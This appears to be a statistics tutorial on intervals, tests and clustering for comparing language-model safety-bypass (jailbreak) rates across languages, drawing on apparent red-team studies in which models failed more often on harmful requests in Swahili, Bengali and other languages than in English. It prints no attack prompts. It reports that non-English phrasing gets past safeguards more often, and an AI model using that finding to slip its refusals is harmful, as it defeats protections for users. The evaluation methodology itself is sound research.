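Statisticians disagree about whether a 95% interval should contain the true value at least 95% of the time or about 95% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% at every true rate. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often much higher than 95%, which makes it wider than necessary. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they prefer a simpler interval related to Wilson's, which adds two bypasses and two non-bypasses to the data before applying the textbook formula. For 0 bypasses out of 75, however, this gives a rather high upper limit of 6.0%.

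Several statisticians objected in comments printed with the article. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little. They pointed out that newer exact methods keep the guarantee with narrower intervals than Clopper–Pearson. With 25 observations and a true rate below 10%, one of these intervals is narrower on average than Wilson's. Brown and colleagues replied that the newer intervals can be up to about 10% wider than Wilson's at other rates, and that most statistical models are only approximately true.

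The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the requests are independent, and when measuring bypass rates, a judge's mistakes or related prompts can easily break those conditions. For 0 of 75, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson upper limits differ by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the error a poor judge could introduce. Using either one instead of the textbook interval matters much more than which of the two is used.

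Wilson's interval is a good default for a table of bypass rates by language. The Clopper–Pearson interval is safer when someone will rely on a limit, for instance when a developer says a bypass rate is below 5%, or when a language has only one or two bypasses and the lower limit matters. A Bayesian interval is most useful when there is trustworthy earlier evidence about the same model, or when the rate feeds into a further calculation. With so few bypasses, the researcher should state the prior and show the result under at least one other prior.

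### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two languages' separate intervals overlap is a common but poor way to compare them, because the intervals can overlap even when chance would rarely produce so large a difference. On contextual requests, Gaikwad's Wilson interval is 0% to 13.3% for English (0 of 25) and 11.5% to 43.4% for Swahili (6 of 25). These intervals overlap, but if the language made no difference and the 50 answers were independent, all six bypasses would fall in the same language only 2.2% of the time.

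Checking whether two 95% intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference because it adds the two margins of error together, as if both samples were off by the full margin in opposite directions. If each rate has a standard error of s, the intervals separate only when the rates are more than 2 × 1.96s, or 3.92s, apart. But the standard error of the difference between two independent rates is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so a gap of 1.96 × 1.41s, or 2.77s, is enough for significance at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals to separate lowers the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 0.6%, but it also misses many real differences.

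Checking whether one language's observed rate falls outside the other's interval is too lenient, because it ignores the uncertainty in the first rate. If both rates have standard error s, this check requires a gap of only 1.96s and would find a difference about 17% of the time when the true rates are equal. An interval for the difference or ratio itself correctly accounts for the uncertainty in both rates.

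## Comparing two languages when bypasses are few

Suppose a model produces 2 bypasses in 75 harmful requests in one language and 6 in 75 in another. The bypass rates are 2.7% and 8.0%, so the rate ratio is 3.0 and the rate difference is 5.3 percentage points. The methods below estimate the uncertainty in both figures, treating the two sets of answers as independent, as if each language had its own random sample of requests. Most studies use the same requests in every language and so need paired tests, but the independent case is simpler, and small counts cause much the same difficulties in both.

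### An interval for the rate ratio

The ratio of two bypass rates lies between 0 and 1 if the second language has the lower rate, but can be anything above 1 if it has the higher rate. Taking the logarithm makes the scale symmetric around 0, so ln(3) is 1.10 and ln(1/3) is −1.10. Statisticians therefore calculate an interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then convert it back.

For a bypasses in n₁ requests in one language and b bypasses in n₂ requests in the other, the standard error of the log ratio is approximately:

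√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

The formula comes from the sampling variance of a single observed rate, p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes ln(p) by 1/p times as much, so the variance of the logarithm is p(1 − p)/n divided by p², which simplifies to 1/(np) − 1/n. The researcher replaces np, the expected number of bypasses, with the observed count, then adds the variances for the two languages.

With bypass counts of 6 of 75 and 2 of 75, the standard error of the log ratio is √(1/6 − 1/75 + 1/2 − 1/75), or 0.80. The 95% interval for the log ratio is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.80, or −0.47 to 2.67, which corresponds to a rate ratio of 0.63 to 14.4. The model could be fourteen times as likely to fail in the language with 6 bypasses as in the other, or it could be somewhat less likely.

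The same ratio of 3.0 can come with very different intervals:

| Second language | First language | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 75 | 2 of 75 | 0.63 to 14.4 |
| 6 of 7,500 | 2 of 7,500 | 0.61 to 14.9 |
| 60 of 750 | 20 of 750 | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| 60 of 750 | 2 of 75 | 0.75 to 12.0 |
| 6 of 75 | 20 of 750 | 1.2 to 7.2 |

In the second row, the researcher tested a hundred times as many requests but found the same eight bypasses, and the interval is slightly wider than in the first row. The precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of bypasses. A study of thousands of prompts can therefore have sparse data, meaning very few bypasses in at least one language.

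The smaller bypass count contributes most to the width of the interval. In the original example, the first language's two bypasses add 1/2 to the sum under the square root, while the second language's six add only 1/6. Extra requests are therefore most useful in the language with fewer bypasses. Testing ten times as many requests in the first language alone narrows the interval a great deal (last row), while doing the same in the second language alone barely helps (fourth row). Researchers who test English only briefly because it rarely fails are leaving out the requests that would narrow the interval most.

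### How strongly a 6–2 split supports a real gap

An interval shows which ratios of bypass rates are compatible with the data, but not how much better one ratio fits the data than another. A likelihood ratio measures that difference in fit by dividing the probability of the observed result under one hypothesis by its probability under another.

If bypasses are rare, both languages get the same number of requests, and the true rate ratio is R, then each bypass has a probability of R/(R + 1) of being in the second language. That is 3/4 for a threefold gap and 1/2 for no gap. Given eight bypasses in total, the probability of a 6–2 split is:

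threefold gap: 28 × (3/4)⁶ × (1/4)² = 31.1%
no gap: 28 × (1/2)⁸ = 10.9%

The 28 is the number of ways to choose which six of the eight bypasses are in the second language. The likelihood ratio is 31.1/10.9, or about 2.8, so the split is only 2.8 times as likely if the true ratio is 3 as it is if the languages do not differ. Other true ratios explain the split almost as well:

| True rate ratio | Probability of a 6–2 split | Likelihood ratio against no gap |
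|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 20.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 27.3% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 31.1% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 26.0% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 13.1% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.7% | 0.4 |

A ratio of 3 fits the data best because it is the ratio in the sample, so 2.8 is the strongest case these data can provide against "no gap". A researcher who had no ratio in mind beforehand has a weaker case. If every share of bypasses in the second language, from 0% to 100%, seemed equally plausible before the test, the average probability of a 6–2 split is 1/9, or 11.1%, barely more than the 10.9% under no gap.

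The split is better evidence about the direction of a gap. It is 81 times as likely if the second language has three times the bypass rate of the first as it is if the rates are reversed. The evidence grows quickly with more bypasses. A 60–20 split, with the same ratio of 3, is about 35,000 times as likely under a threefold gap as under no gap.

To draw a conclusion from a likelihood ratio, a reader also needs a prior, the odds they would have given before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. For a reader who thought a threefold gap and no gap equally likely, the new odds are 2.8 to 1 in favor of the gap, a probability of 74%. A reader who gave the gap only a 20% chance, perhaps because recent models had shown little difference, would raise this to 42%, and one who gave it 80% would end at 92%. With eight bypasses, reasonable readers can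 therefore still disagree about whether the gap is probably real. After a 60–20 split, all three would be practically certain that a threefold gap was a better explanation than no gap.

### When one language has no bypasses

In Gaikwad's study, 6 of 25 contextual requests in Swahili produced bypasses, and none of 25 in English did. Because the English count is zero, the rate ratio and its standard error are undefined. A common remedy is to add a small number, usually 0.5, to all four cells of the two-by-two table. This raises the total for each language from 25 to 26 and gives a ratio of 6.5/0.5, or 13.

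The choice of 0.5 is a convention, and other choices give very different ratios:

| Added to each cell | Rate ratio | 95% interval for the ratio | Rate difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Infinite | None | 24.0 |
| 0.1 | 61 | 0.12 to 31,000 | 23.8 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 0.77 to 219 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.92 to 53 | 22.2 |

The correction largely determines the estimate. With the same data, the model appears 13 times as likely to fail in Swahili if 0.5 is added to the English cell, and 61 times as likely if 0.1 is added. The added 0.5 also accounts for nearly all of the interval's width, because 1/0.5 contributes 2 of the 2.08 under the square root. More elaborate corrections adjust the added amount to the size of each group, but this doesn't help when both languages have the same number of prompts. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* points out that one such method is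 then identical to adding 0.5.

The rate difference needs no correction and hardly changes with one. It is 24 percentage points, and a method that Robert Newcombe published in 1998 gives a 95% interval of 5.7 to 43.4 points. Newcombe's interval combines the Wilson intervals for the two separate rates. If the second language has an observed rate of p̂₁ and a Wilson interval from l₁ to u₁, and the first has p̂₂, l₂ and u₂, the limits are:

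lower limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)
upper limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The lower limit allows for the fact that the second language's true rate could be lower than observed and the first language's could be higher. This method is less strict than checking whether the two intervals overlap, because it squares the two margins before adding them.

Koopman's score interval for the ratio, described below, handles a zero without invented data. For these counts it runs from 1.7 to infinity. It has no upper limit because the true English rate could be extremely close to zero, which would make the true ratio enormous. Counts of 6 and 0 can support "at least 1.7 times as likely, with no upper limit", but not "13 times as likely".

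### Why sparse data exaggerate ratios

Even without zeros, estimated ratios tend to be too far from 1 when events are few. Epidemiologists call this sparse data bias, and Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016) describe two causes in *Sparse data bias*. The usual method of fitting a regression, maximum likelihood, chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. With few events, these coefficients are on average too far from zero. Converting a coefficient from a logarithm back to a ratio adds a further upward bias.

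Converting log ratios back to ratios can raise their average. If one study finds a ratio of 3 and another finds 1/3, the logarithms average to zero, which means no gap, but the ratios average 1.67. The average ratio is also too high when each study finds eight bypasses in total across the two languages. If the languages do not differ, the average is 1.4 after leaving out studies that find no bypasses in one of the languages. If the true ratio is 3, a tenth of studies will find no bypasses in the first language, which makes their ratio infinite, and the rest will average 3.6.

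Greenland and colleagues warn that the bias often gets worse when researchers adjust for other variables. In one of their examples, a study of patients who needed intensive care after a joint replacement, the unadjusted odds ratio was 10.6 for having ever smoked and 1.02 for using cement in the operation, so cement seemed to make no difference. After adjustment for 12 variables, the odds ratios rose to 65 for smoking and 56 for cement, and the interval for cement ran from 1.6 to 1,894. These estimates would be implausible to any doctor, even though the study had 120 intensive care admissions, or ten per variable, which satisfies a popular rule of thumb for regression.

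Adjustment has this effect because it divides the data into smaller cells. If a researcher with a 6–2 split adjusts for four categories of harm, the bypasses might divide into 2–0, 2–1, 1–1 and 1–0, which makes the ratio infinite in two of the four categories. The regression combines the categories into a single estimate for language, but it also has to estimate how dangerous each category is from only one, two or three bypasses. Errors in those estimates affect the estimate for language. Correcting for real differences between the groups can move a ratio in either direction, so a ratio that keeps moving away from 1 as variables are added is a warning sign of this problem.

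*Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) measured the bias by simulating 1,000 datasets for each of many combinations of sample size, number of events and number of variables. The bias depended strongly on the number of events and on how rare the exposure was, but not much on the total sample size. In one setting with four variables, about five events among 100 people and an exposure that affected only 5% of them, the average estimated odds ratio was 3.9 when the true value was 1, and 7.4 when it was 4. Adjusting for more variables does not always increase the bias. When the exposure had no real effect, the bias shrank as variables were added, which Gosho and colleagues attribute to how those variables were distributed.

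Comparing two languages with equal numbers of prompts is a milder case than an exposure of 5%, which is more like one language out of twenty. Researchers who use the same prompts in every language also have little reason to adjust for the type of request, because every language has the same mix. With only eight bypasses, balancing the groups by design is better than correcting for an imbalance afterwards.

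### Penalised and Bayesian estimates

If a researcher needs a regression, the standard remedy for sparse data bias is penalisation, which shrinks coefficient estimates towards zero. Ordinary maximum likelihood maximises the log-likelihood, l(β), where β is the log odds ratio. A penalised method maximises l(β) plus a term that falls as β moves away from zero.

Firth's method, from 1993, is the best-known version and uses a penalty that depends only on the structure of the data. For a simple two-by-two table, it gives the same odds ratio as adding 0.5 to each cell. Its estimate is always finite but can still be far too large. In the simulation setting above with a true odds ratio of 1, Firth's estimates averaged 4.9, worse than ordinary maximum likelihood. Gosho and colleagues advise against both methods when there are at most ten events and at most a tenth of the sample has the exposure.

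Greenland and colleagues prefer a penalty based on outside knowledge. They illustrate it with a study of childhood leukaemia near a nuclear reprocessing plant. Three of the four children with leukaemia had fathers with high radiation exposure, compared with one of the 20 children without leukaemia. The odds ratio is (3 × 19)/(1 × 1), or 57, and counting one of the three exposed cases as unexposed would reduce it to 19. They reason that if the true odds ratio were above 40, there would probably have been a massive outbreak among exposed families, and if it were below 1/40, radiation would protect almost perfectly against leukaemia. Nearly everyone could therefore agree that it is between 1/40 and 40.

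A weakly informative prior expresses this kind of knowledge. It rules out absurd values and leaves the rest to the data. To put 95% of the prior probability between 1/39 and 39, the researcher adds this penalty to the log-likelihood:

β − 2 × ln(1 + e^β)

Ordinary software can do this if the researcher adds two artificial records to the data, one exposed case and one exposed non-case, and codes them so that they affect only the coefficient for exposure. This lowers the leukaemia estimate from 57 to 11.6, whereas Firth's method lowers it to 30.3.

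For Gaikwad's contextual requests, with 6 of 25 in Swahili and 0 of 25 in English, the methods give these odds ratios:

| Method | 95% prior range for the odds ratio | Estimated odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | None | Infinite |
| Firth | None stated | 17 |
| Very weak prior | 1/648 to 648 | 16 |
| Weak prior | 1/39 to 39 | 8.2 |
| Strong prior | 1/4 to 4 | 2.4 |

The estimates vary about as much as they did with different zero-cell corrections, so penalisation does not supply the missing information. Its advantage is that readers can see the assumption and dispute it. They can judge whether a 39-fold difference in odds between two languages is believable, but they can't judge whether adding 0.5 of a bypass is reasonable. With the weak prior, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 1.4 to 157. For the less extreme comparison of 6 of 75 against 2 of 75, the same prior reduces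 the odds ratio from 3.2 to 2.4.

The interval of 1.4 to 157 comes from the profile likelihood. Its limits correspond to the values of β at which the best achievable fit becomes clearly worse. Greenland and colleagues recommend this method over the usual "estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors" when data are sparse. In the leukaemia study, the usual unpenalised interval was 2.8 to 1,177 and the profile-likelihood interval was 3.9 to 2,392.

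The best prior depends on the true odds ratio, which the researcher does not know. In a simulation by Gosho and colleagues, the method that shrank estimates most did best when the true odds ratio was 1, with an average estimate of 1.3. When the true odds ratio was 4, that method's average estimate was only 1.7, which would have hidden most of a real effect, while the very weak prior did best, with an average of 4.4. Gosho and colleagues suggest reporting results under several priors, because a researcher who hopes to find an effect might otherwise choose the weakest one.

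A simpler Bayesian approach puts a prior on each language's rate instead of on their ratio. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using uniform priors, drawing a few thousand values from each language's posterior, and calculating the difference or odds ratio for each pair of draws. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The share of pairs in which the language with more observed bypasses has the higher rate estimates the probability that its true rate is higher. This probability is 92% for 6 of 75 against 2 of 75, and 99.5% for 6 of 25 against 0 of 25.

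That 92% is consistent with the 74% from the likelihood ratio and even prior odds. The 74% comes from comparing a threefold gap with no gap at all. The 92% is the probability of a gap of any size in that direction, even a trivial one, under uniform priors that give zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal.

### Which interval or test to use

Score intervals extend the idea behind Wilson's interval to two groups. To decide whether a ratio of 2 belongs in the interval, the method finds the best-fitting pair of rates in which one is exactly twice the other, then checks whether the observed counts could plausibly arise by chance from those rates. Koopman's interval does this for ratios, and the Miettinen–Nurminen interval for ratios or differences. For 6 of 75 against 2 of 75, Koopman's interval for the ratio is 0.72 to 12.7, compared with 0.63 to 14.4 from the log formula.

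Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, compared the exact coverage of more than a dozen methods. They also applied the methods to a trial in children whose hearts had stopped, in which 7 of 34 survived for a day after a standard dose of epinephrine and 1 of 34 after a high dose. The trial had only eight survivors, which is about as few as the bypasses in many comparisons of bypass rates.

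| Measure | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio (7.0) | Log formula | 0.91 to 54 |
| | Log formula with 0.5 added | 0.92 to 27 |
| | Koopman | 1.21 to 43 |
| Odds ratio (8.6) | Exact, from Fisher's test | 0.97 to 397 |
| | Mid-P (Baptista–Pike) | 1.33 to 99 |
| Rate difference (18 points) | Textbook | 2.9 to 32 points |
| | Newcombe | 1.9 to 34 points |
| | Miettinen–Nurminen | 2.8 to 34 points |

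The choice of method affects the ratios far more than the difference. It determines whether the interval for the ratio includes 1, the value for no difference between the doses.

For ratios, Koopman's coverage was almost always closest to 95%. The log formula was usually wider than necessary, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend it only with at least 75 observations in each group. An earlier comparison by Price and Bonett found instead that the log formula's coverage was far too low. The disagreement seems to come from samples with a zero count. Fagerland and colleagues treated the log intervals for those samples as running from zero to infinity, which always contains the true ratio. When they left such samples out, they got results like Price and Bonett's. This matters for bypass rates because, with a true rate of 2.7% and 75 requests, 13% of studies would find no bypasses. Koopman's coverage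 can also fall below 95% when rates are low and the groups differ in size.

The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval on the difference between two rates adds their variances and takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference. With ten observations per group, the interval contained the true difference 92% to 94% of the time in most situations, and less often when a rate was below 5%. It generally needed about 100 observations per group to reach 95%. Newcombe's interval did well with 40 or more per group. In smaller samples with both rates near zero, none of the simple methods was reliable, and Fagerland and colleagues recommend the exact Agresti–Min method, which needs specialist software.

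These methods differ less as samples grow. When *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* applied five of them to antibiotic trials, the median interval width ranged only from 13.0 to 13.6 percentage points. The new drug counted as no worse than the old one in 170 of 216 trials under the textbook method and in 165 under Miettinen–Nurminen.

Some researchers report only the p-value from a test, which is the probability of a result at least as uneven as the observed one if the languages did not differ. Fisher's exact test takes the total number of bypasses as fixed and calculates the probability of every possible split between the languages. It gives a p-value of 2.2% for 6 bypasses in 25 requests against 0 in 25, and 28% for 6 in 75 against 2 in 75. Gaikwad used the one-sided version, which counts only splits in the expected direction, to compare English with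 the other five languages combined. English had 0 bypasses in 75 answers and the others had 35 in 375, which gave a p-value of 0.13%. The test treats all 450 answers as independent, although the same 75 requests appear in every language.

Fisher's test is conservative because a small number of bypasses can split between the languages in only a few ways, so its p-values move in large steps. The mid-P method makes the test less conservative by counting only half the probability of the observed split, plus the full probability of more extreme ones. It gives p-values of 1.1% and 17% for the same two comparisons, and 3.0% for the epinephrine trial, where Fisher's test gives 5.4%. Mid-P tests can exceed their stated error rate, but lecture slides from NTNU (2018), a Norwegian university, describe the violations as usually not serious.

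Later simulations support the same general ranking. Bowyer and colleagues compared two independent groups and found that, in small samples, coverage was far below target for the textbook interval for a difference and well above target for the odds-ratio interval from Fisher's test. Their Bayesian intervals were close to the target for both measures, although the true rates again came from the uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. They cite a 1969 mathematical result that explains why Fisher's test is conservative. The test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with priors that assume one group almost always succeeds and the other almost always fails. *Obtaining Valid Compatibility Intervals for Sequence Symmetry Analyses Utilizing Active Comparators*, a simulation study for drug safety research, reports overall coverage of 95.1% for Miettinen–Nurminen and 95.5% for the Baptista–Pike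 mid-P interval, the closest to 95% of the methods compared.

For two languages with few bypasses, Newcombe's interval for the difference and Koopman's for the ratio are good defaults, with a mid-P test if a p-value is needed. Researchers should check which method their software uses. The Python library statsmodels defaults to Newcombe's interval for differences but to the log formula with 0.5 added for ratios, so users have to request the score interval. PSIAIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* reports that the R package gsDesign provides score intervals for differences, ratios and odds ratios, while cardx offers only the textbook interval for a difference.

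### Estimates that pass a significance filter

Researchers often call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, and significant results are more likely to be published and quoted. In a small study, only exaggerated estimates reach significance.

Suppose a study of 75 requests in each language finds eight bypasses in total. A 6–2 split is not significant. A 7–1 split is significant by the mid-P or score test (though not by Fisher's), and so is an 8–0 split. The smallest significant ratio between the two bypass rates is therefore 7. If the true ratio is 3, the study has a 37% chance of a significant result in the right direction, and every such result overstates the ratio by more than a factor of two. If the true ratio is 1.5, the chance is about 11%, and the estimated ratio is still at least 7. At that true ratio, about one significant result in 14 would be in the wrong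 direction, with the safer language showing at least seven times the bypass rate of the other. With 80 bypasses, a 49–31 split is significant, which is a ratio of about 1.6.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose measuring this problem with a design analysis. The researcher assumes a realistic true effect, based on evidence from outside the study, and calculates three quantities for studies of the same size. The first is power, the chance of a significant result. The second is the share of significant results that have the wrong sign. The third is the exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. If estimates follow a bell curve, significant results from a study with 80% power overstate the effect by only 12% on average. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below about 50%, and wrong signs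 become a problem when it is below about 10%.

Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which reported that attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Of the most attractive parents' first children, 56% were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 and was statistically significant. But in other research, factors such as parental age and birth order change the share of girls by at most about 2 points, and even famine changes it by no more than about 3. If the true difference were 1 point, which Gelman and Carlin consider too generous, a significant estimate from this study would be eight times too large on average and would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign. Even a sample of nearly 3,000 people was too small to measure such a small effect reliably.

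They also argue that a significant result is no more impressive for coming from a small study. The study had to overestimate the effect to reach significance. If researchers plan a follow-up study around the published estimate, a sample that is too small will look large enough.

The same selection occurs when readers notice only the significant entries in a table. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents in conversations of several turns, compares six languages with English using hazard ratios, which compare how readily a bypass occurs as a conversation proceeds. It gives a 95% interval for each language and highlights those that exclude 1. In the highlighted results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was more easily jailbroken in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen3-Next was less easily jailbroken in Hindi and Telugu. Printing all the intervals is good practice, but someone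 who quotes only the highlighted ones will tend to pick estimates that are too far from 1, in either direction.

A design analysis is only as reliable as the true effect it assumes. Earlier studies are the obvious source for the size of a language gap, but their estimates may also have been selected for significance, so Gelman and Carlin advise trying a range of values. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* objects that a sceptic can always assume a tiny effect and conclude that any significant result is exaggerated. It suggests instead reporting the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would have been significant. This requires no guess about the true effect, and in the example above it is the ratio of 7. In an exchange that Lakens (2025) published in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, Gelman described the calculations as mainly of rhetorical value for designing studies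 and interpreting their results.

Cultural Cognition's *Do Type S and Type M errors reflect confirmation bias?!* recommends likelihood ratios as better protection against being misled by small studies. In the example, a 7–1 split is 8.5 times as likely under a threefold gap as under no gap, and 2.9 times as likely under a 1.5-fold gap. The split is therefore moderate evidence that the second language has the higher bypass rate, but it does not establish that the rate is seven times as high.

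## Allowing for repeated use of the same prompts

Newcombe's interval, Koopman's interval and Fisher's test all treat answers as independent. In most studies they are related, because researchers translate one list of requests into every language, and some also give the model each prompt several times. A request that produces a bypass once is more likely than other requests to do so again, in another language or on another attempt. This makes comparisons between languages more precise, because every language gets the same easy and hard requests. But it makes an average over many answers less precise, because ten answers to one request are weaker evidence about other requests than one answer to each of ten requests.

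### Comparing two languages request by request

In a paired design, each request has one of four outcomes: a bypass in both languages, in neither, or in only one of them. For English and Swahili in Gaikwad's six-language experiment, the numbers of requests are:

| | Bypass in English | No bypass in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass in Swahili | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| No bypass in Swahili | 0 | 67 | 67 |
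| Total | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Filling in this table normally requires the result for every request. Here the published totals are enough. English had no bypasses, so all eight Swahili bypasses must come from requests that the model handled safely in English.

The 67 requests with the same outcome in both languages give no hint about which language has the higher bypass rate. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, which are the requests that produced a bypass in one language and not in the other. If language made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With d discordant pairs, of which s go in the less common direction, the exact two-sided p-value is:

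p = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, s)] × (1/2)^d

C(d, x) is the number of ways to choose x pairs out of d. For Swahili, d is 8 and s is 0, so p is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. The results for all five languages are:

| Compared with English | Discordant pairs | Exact p-value | Mid-P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Bengali | 8–0 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Hindi, Yoruba | 7–0 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Tagalog | 5–0 | 6.3% | 3.1% |

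These p-values are not adjusted for having run five tests. The test also has little data to work with. An exact p-value below 5% requires at least six discordant pairs, even if they all go the same way.

Like Fisher's test, McNemar's exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its error rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and equal true rates. The test gave a false alarm 2.0% of the time on average, instead of the intended 5%. With the same mid-P adjustment as for Fisher's test, it averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. In one of their examples, doctors measured an airway problem in 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children had it only afterwards and one had it only before, which gives an exact p-value of 7.0% and a mid-P value of 3.9%. Fagerland and colleagues advise against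 reporting the exact test. The Tagalog result is significant with the mid-P test but not with the exact test.

When both languages have bypasses, the result depends on whether the same requests are responsible. With 6 bypasses in 75 requests in one language and 2 in 75 in the other, as in the earlier example, there are three possibilities:

| Requests with a bypass in both languages | Discordant pairs | Exact p-value | Mid-P value | 95% interval for the difference (percentage points) |
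|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–2 | 28.9% | 18.0% | −2.7 to 14.0 |
| 1 | 5–1 | 21.9% | 12.5% | −2.1 to 13.7 |
| 2 | 4–0 | 12.5% | 6.3% | −0.9 to 13.1 |

The bypass rates are 8.0% and 2.7% in every row, but the evidence for a gap is stronger when the same prompts succeed in both languages. Readers can't tell from the two rates alone which row applies, so researchers should publish the paired counts. Pairing doesn't strengthen the evidence in Gaikwad's comparisons, because no request succeeded in English. For Swahili, Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.6%, almost the same as the 0.8% from McNemar's test.

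### An interval for the paired difference

A p-value doesn't show how large the gap could be. The simplest paired interval starts from the difference in outcomes for each request, which is 1, 0 or −1. If b requests succeeded only in the second language and c only in the first, out of n, then:

difference = (b − c)/n
standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of standard error whenever two sets of answers share the same questions. Intervals based on it are reliable in large studies, but they have the same weakness as the textbook interval for a single rate. With no discordant pairs, the interval has zero width. With a 4–0 split in 75 requests, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of 0.2 to 10.4 percentage points. This excludes zero, even though even the mid-P value is above 5%.

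The intervals in the table come from a better method, the paired version of Newcombe's interval. It combines the Wilson intervals for the two languages, l₁ to u₁ and l₂ to u₂, and subtracts a term for the correlation φ between their outcomes:

lower limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² − 2φ(p̂₁ − l₁)(u₂ − p̂₂) + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)
upper limit = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² − 2φ(u₁ − p̂₁)(p̂₂ − l₂) + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

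Newcombe's method reduces φ when it is positive, as a precaution in small samples, and sets it to zero when one language has no bypasses. The difference between Swahili and English is 10.7 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 19.7. The Swahili rate is very probably higher, but the difference could be small or large.

A Bayesian model is another option. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the textbook paired interval and the bootstrap both had poor coverage in small samples, while a Bayesian model that estimated the correlation did well. They consider unpaired Bayesian intervals a reasonable, simpler substitute, though these are usually wider than necessary because they ignore the repeated use of prompts.

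### What Gaikwad's pooled test supports

Gaikwad's pooled Fisher test compared 35 bypasses in 375 non-English answers with none in 75 English ones and gave a p-value of 0.13%. But the 375 non-English answers were to five translations of each of the same 75 requests.

Survey statisticians measure the cost of such clustering with the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average. Suppose each request gets m answers, each with variance σ², and any two answers to the same request have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². For independent answers it would be mσ². Dividing one by the other gives:

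design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0, the answers can be treated as independent. If ρ is 1, all answers to a request are the same, so those after the first add no information. With five translations and a ρ of 0.4, the design effect is 2.6, so 375 answers give about as much information as 144 independent ones (375/2.6).

The interval around the pooled rate of 9.3% should therefore be wider. The Wilson interval is 6.8% to 12.7% for 375 independent answers and about 5.6% to 15.2% for 144. Kaur (2026) warns in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent answers is only an approximation. Where clustering is substantial, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each request have its own bypass rate.

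Using the same requests in English and the other languages makes the contrast between them more reliable, so it doesn't follow that the p-value of 0.13% is also far too small. A test that compares answers within each request can show this. If language made no difference, the six answers to each request would be interchangeable. For a request with one bypass among its six answers, the chance that the bypass was not in English would be 5/6. For a request with five bypasses, the chance that English had the only safe answer would be 1/6, which is much less than the (5/6)⁵, or 40%, we would get by treating the five bypasses as independent.

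If language made no difference, the chance that none of the 35 bypasses would be in English is highest when each came from a different request, at (5/6)³⁵, or 0.17%. Any overlap lowers it. Gaikwad's counts by language and type of request are consistent with the bypasses falling on as few as ten requests, which would make the chance about 0.002%. So the conclusion that the judge flagged more answers in the other five languages than in English still holds after allowing for repeated prompts. But the pooled test doesn't show that any one language differs from English or that 9.3% is a precise figure.

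### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires a value for ρ. Clustered standard errors avoid this by measuring directly how far answers to the same request move together. For N answers:

clustered standard error = √(T₁² + T₂² + …)/N

Each request has its own T, which is its number of bypasses minus the overall bypass rate times its number of answers. With a rate of 9.3% and five answers per request, a single bypass gives a T of 0.53 and five bypasses give 4.53. The squares are 0.28 and 20.6, so a request that succeeds in all five languages adds far more than five requests that succeed in one language each.

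Gaikwad's pooled rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points if all answers are independent. If answers are clustered by request, the standard error could range from 1.2 points, if the 35 bypasses fell on 35 different requests, to 3.0 points, if they fell on ten. The published counts don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Miller calculated the usual and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a test of 250 maths questions in ten languages. Across all 2,500 answers, the usual standard error was 0.86 points and the clustered one was 1.62. The ratio of 1.88 implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. Refusals may follow a different pattern from arithmetic, but these results are direct evidence that translations of the same question shouldn't be treated as independent questions.

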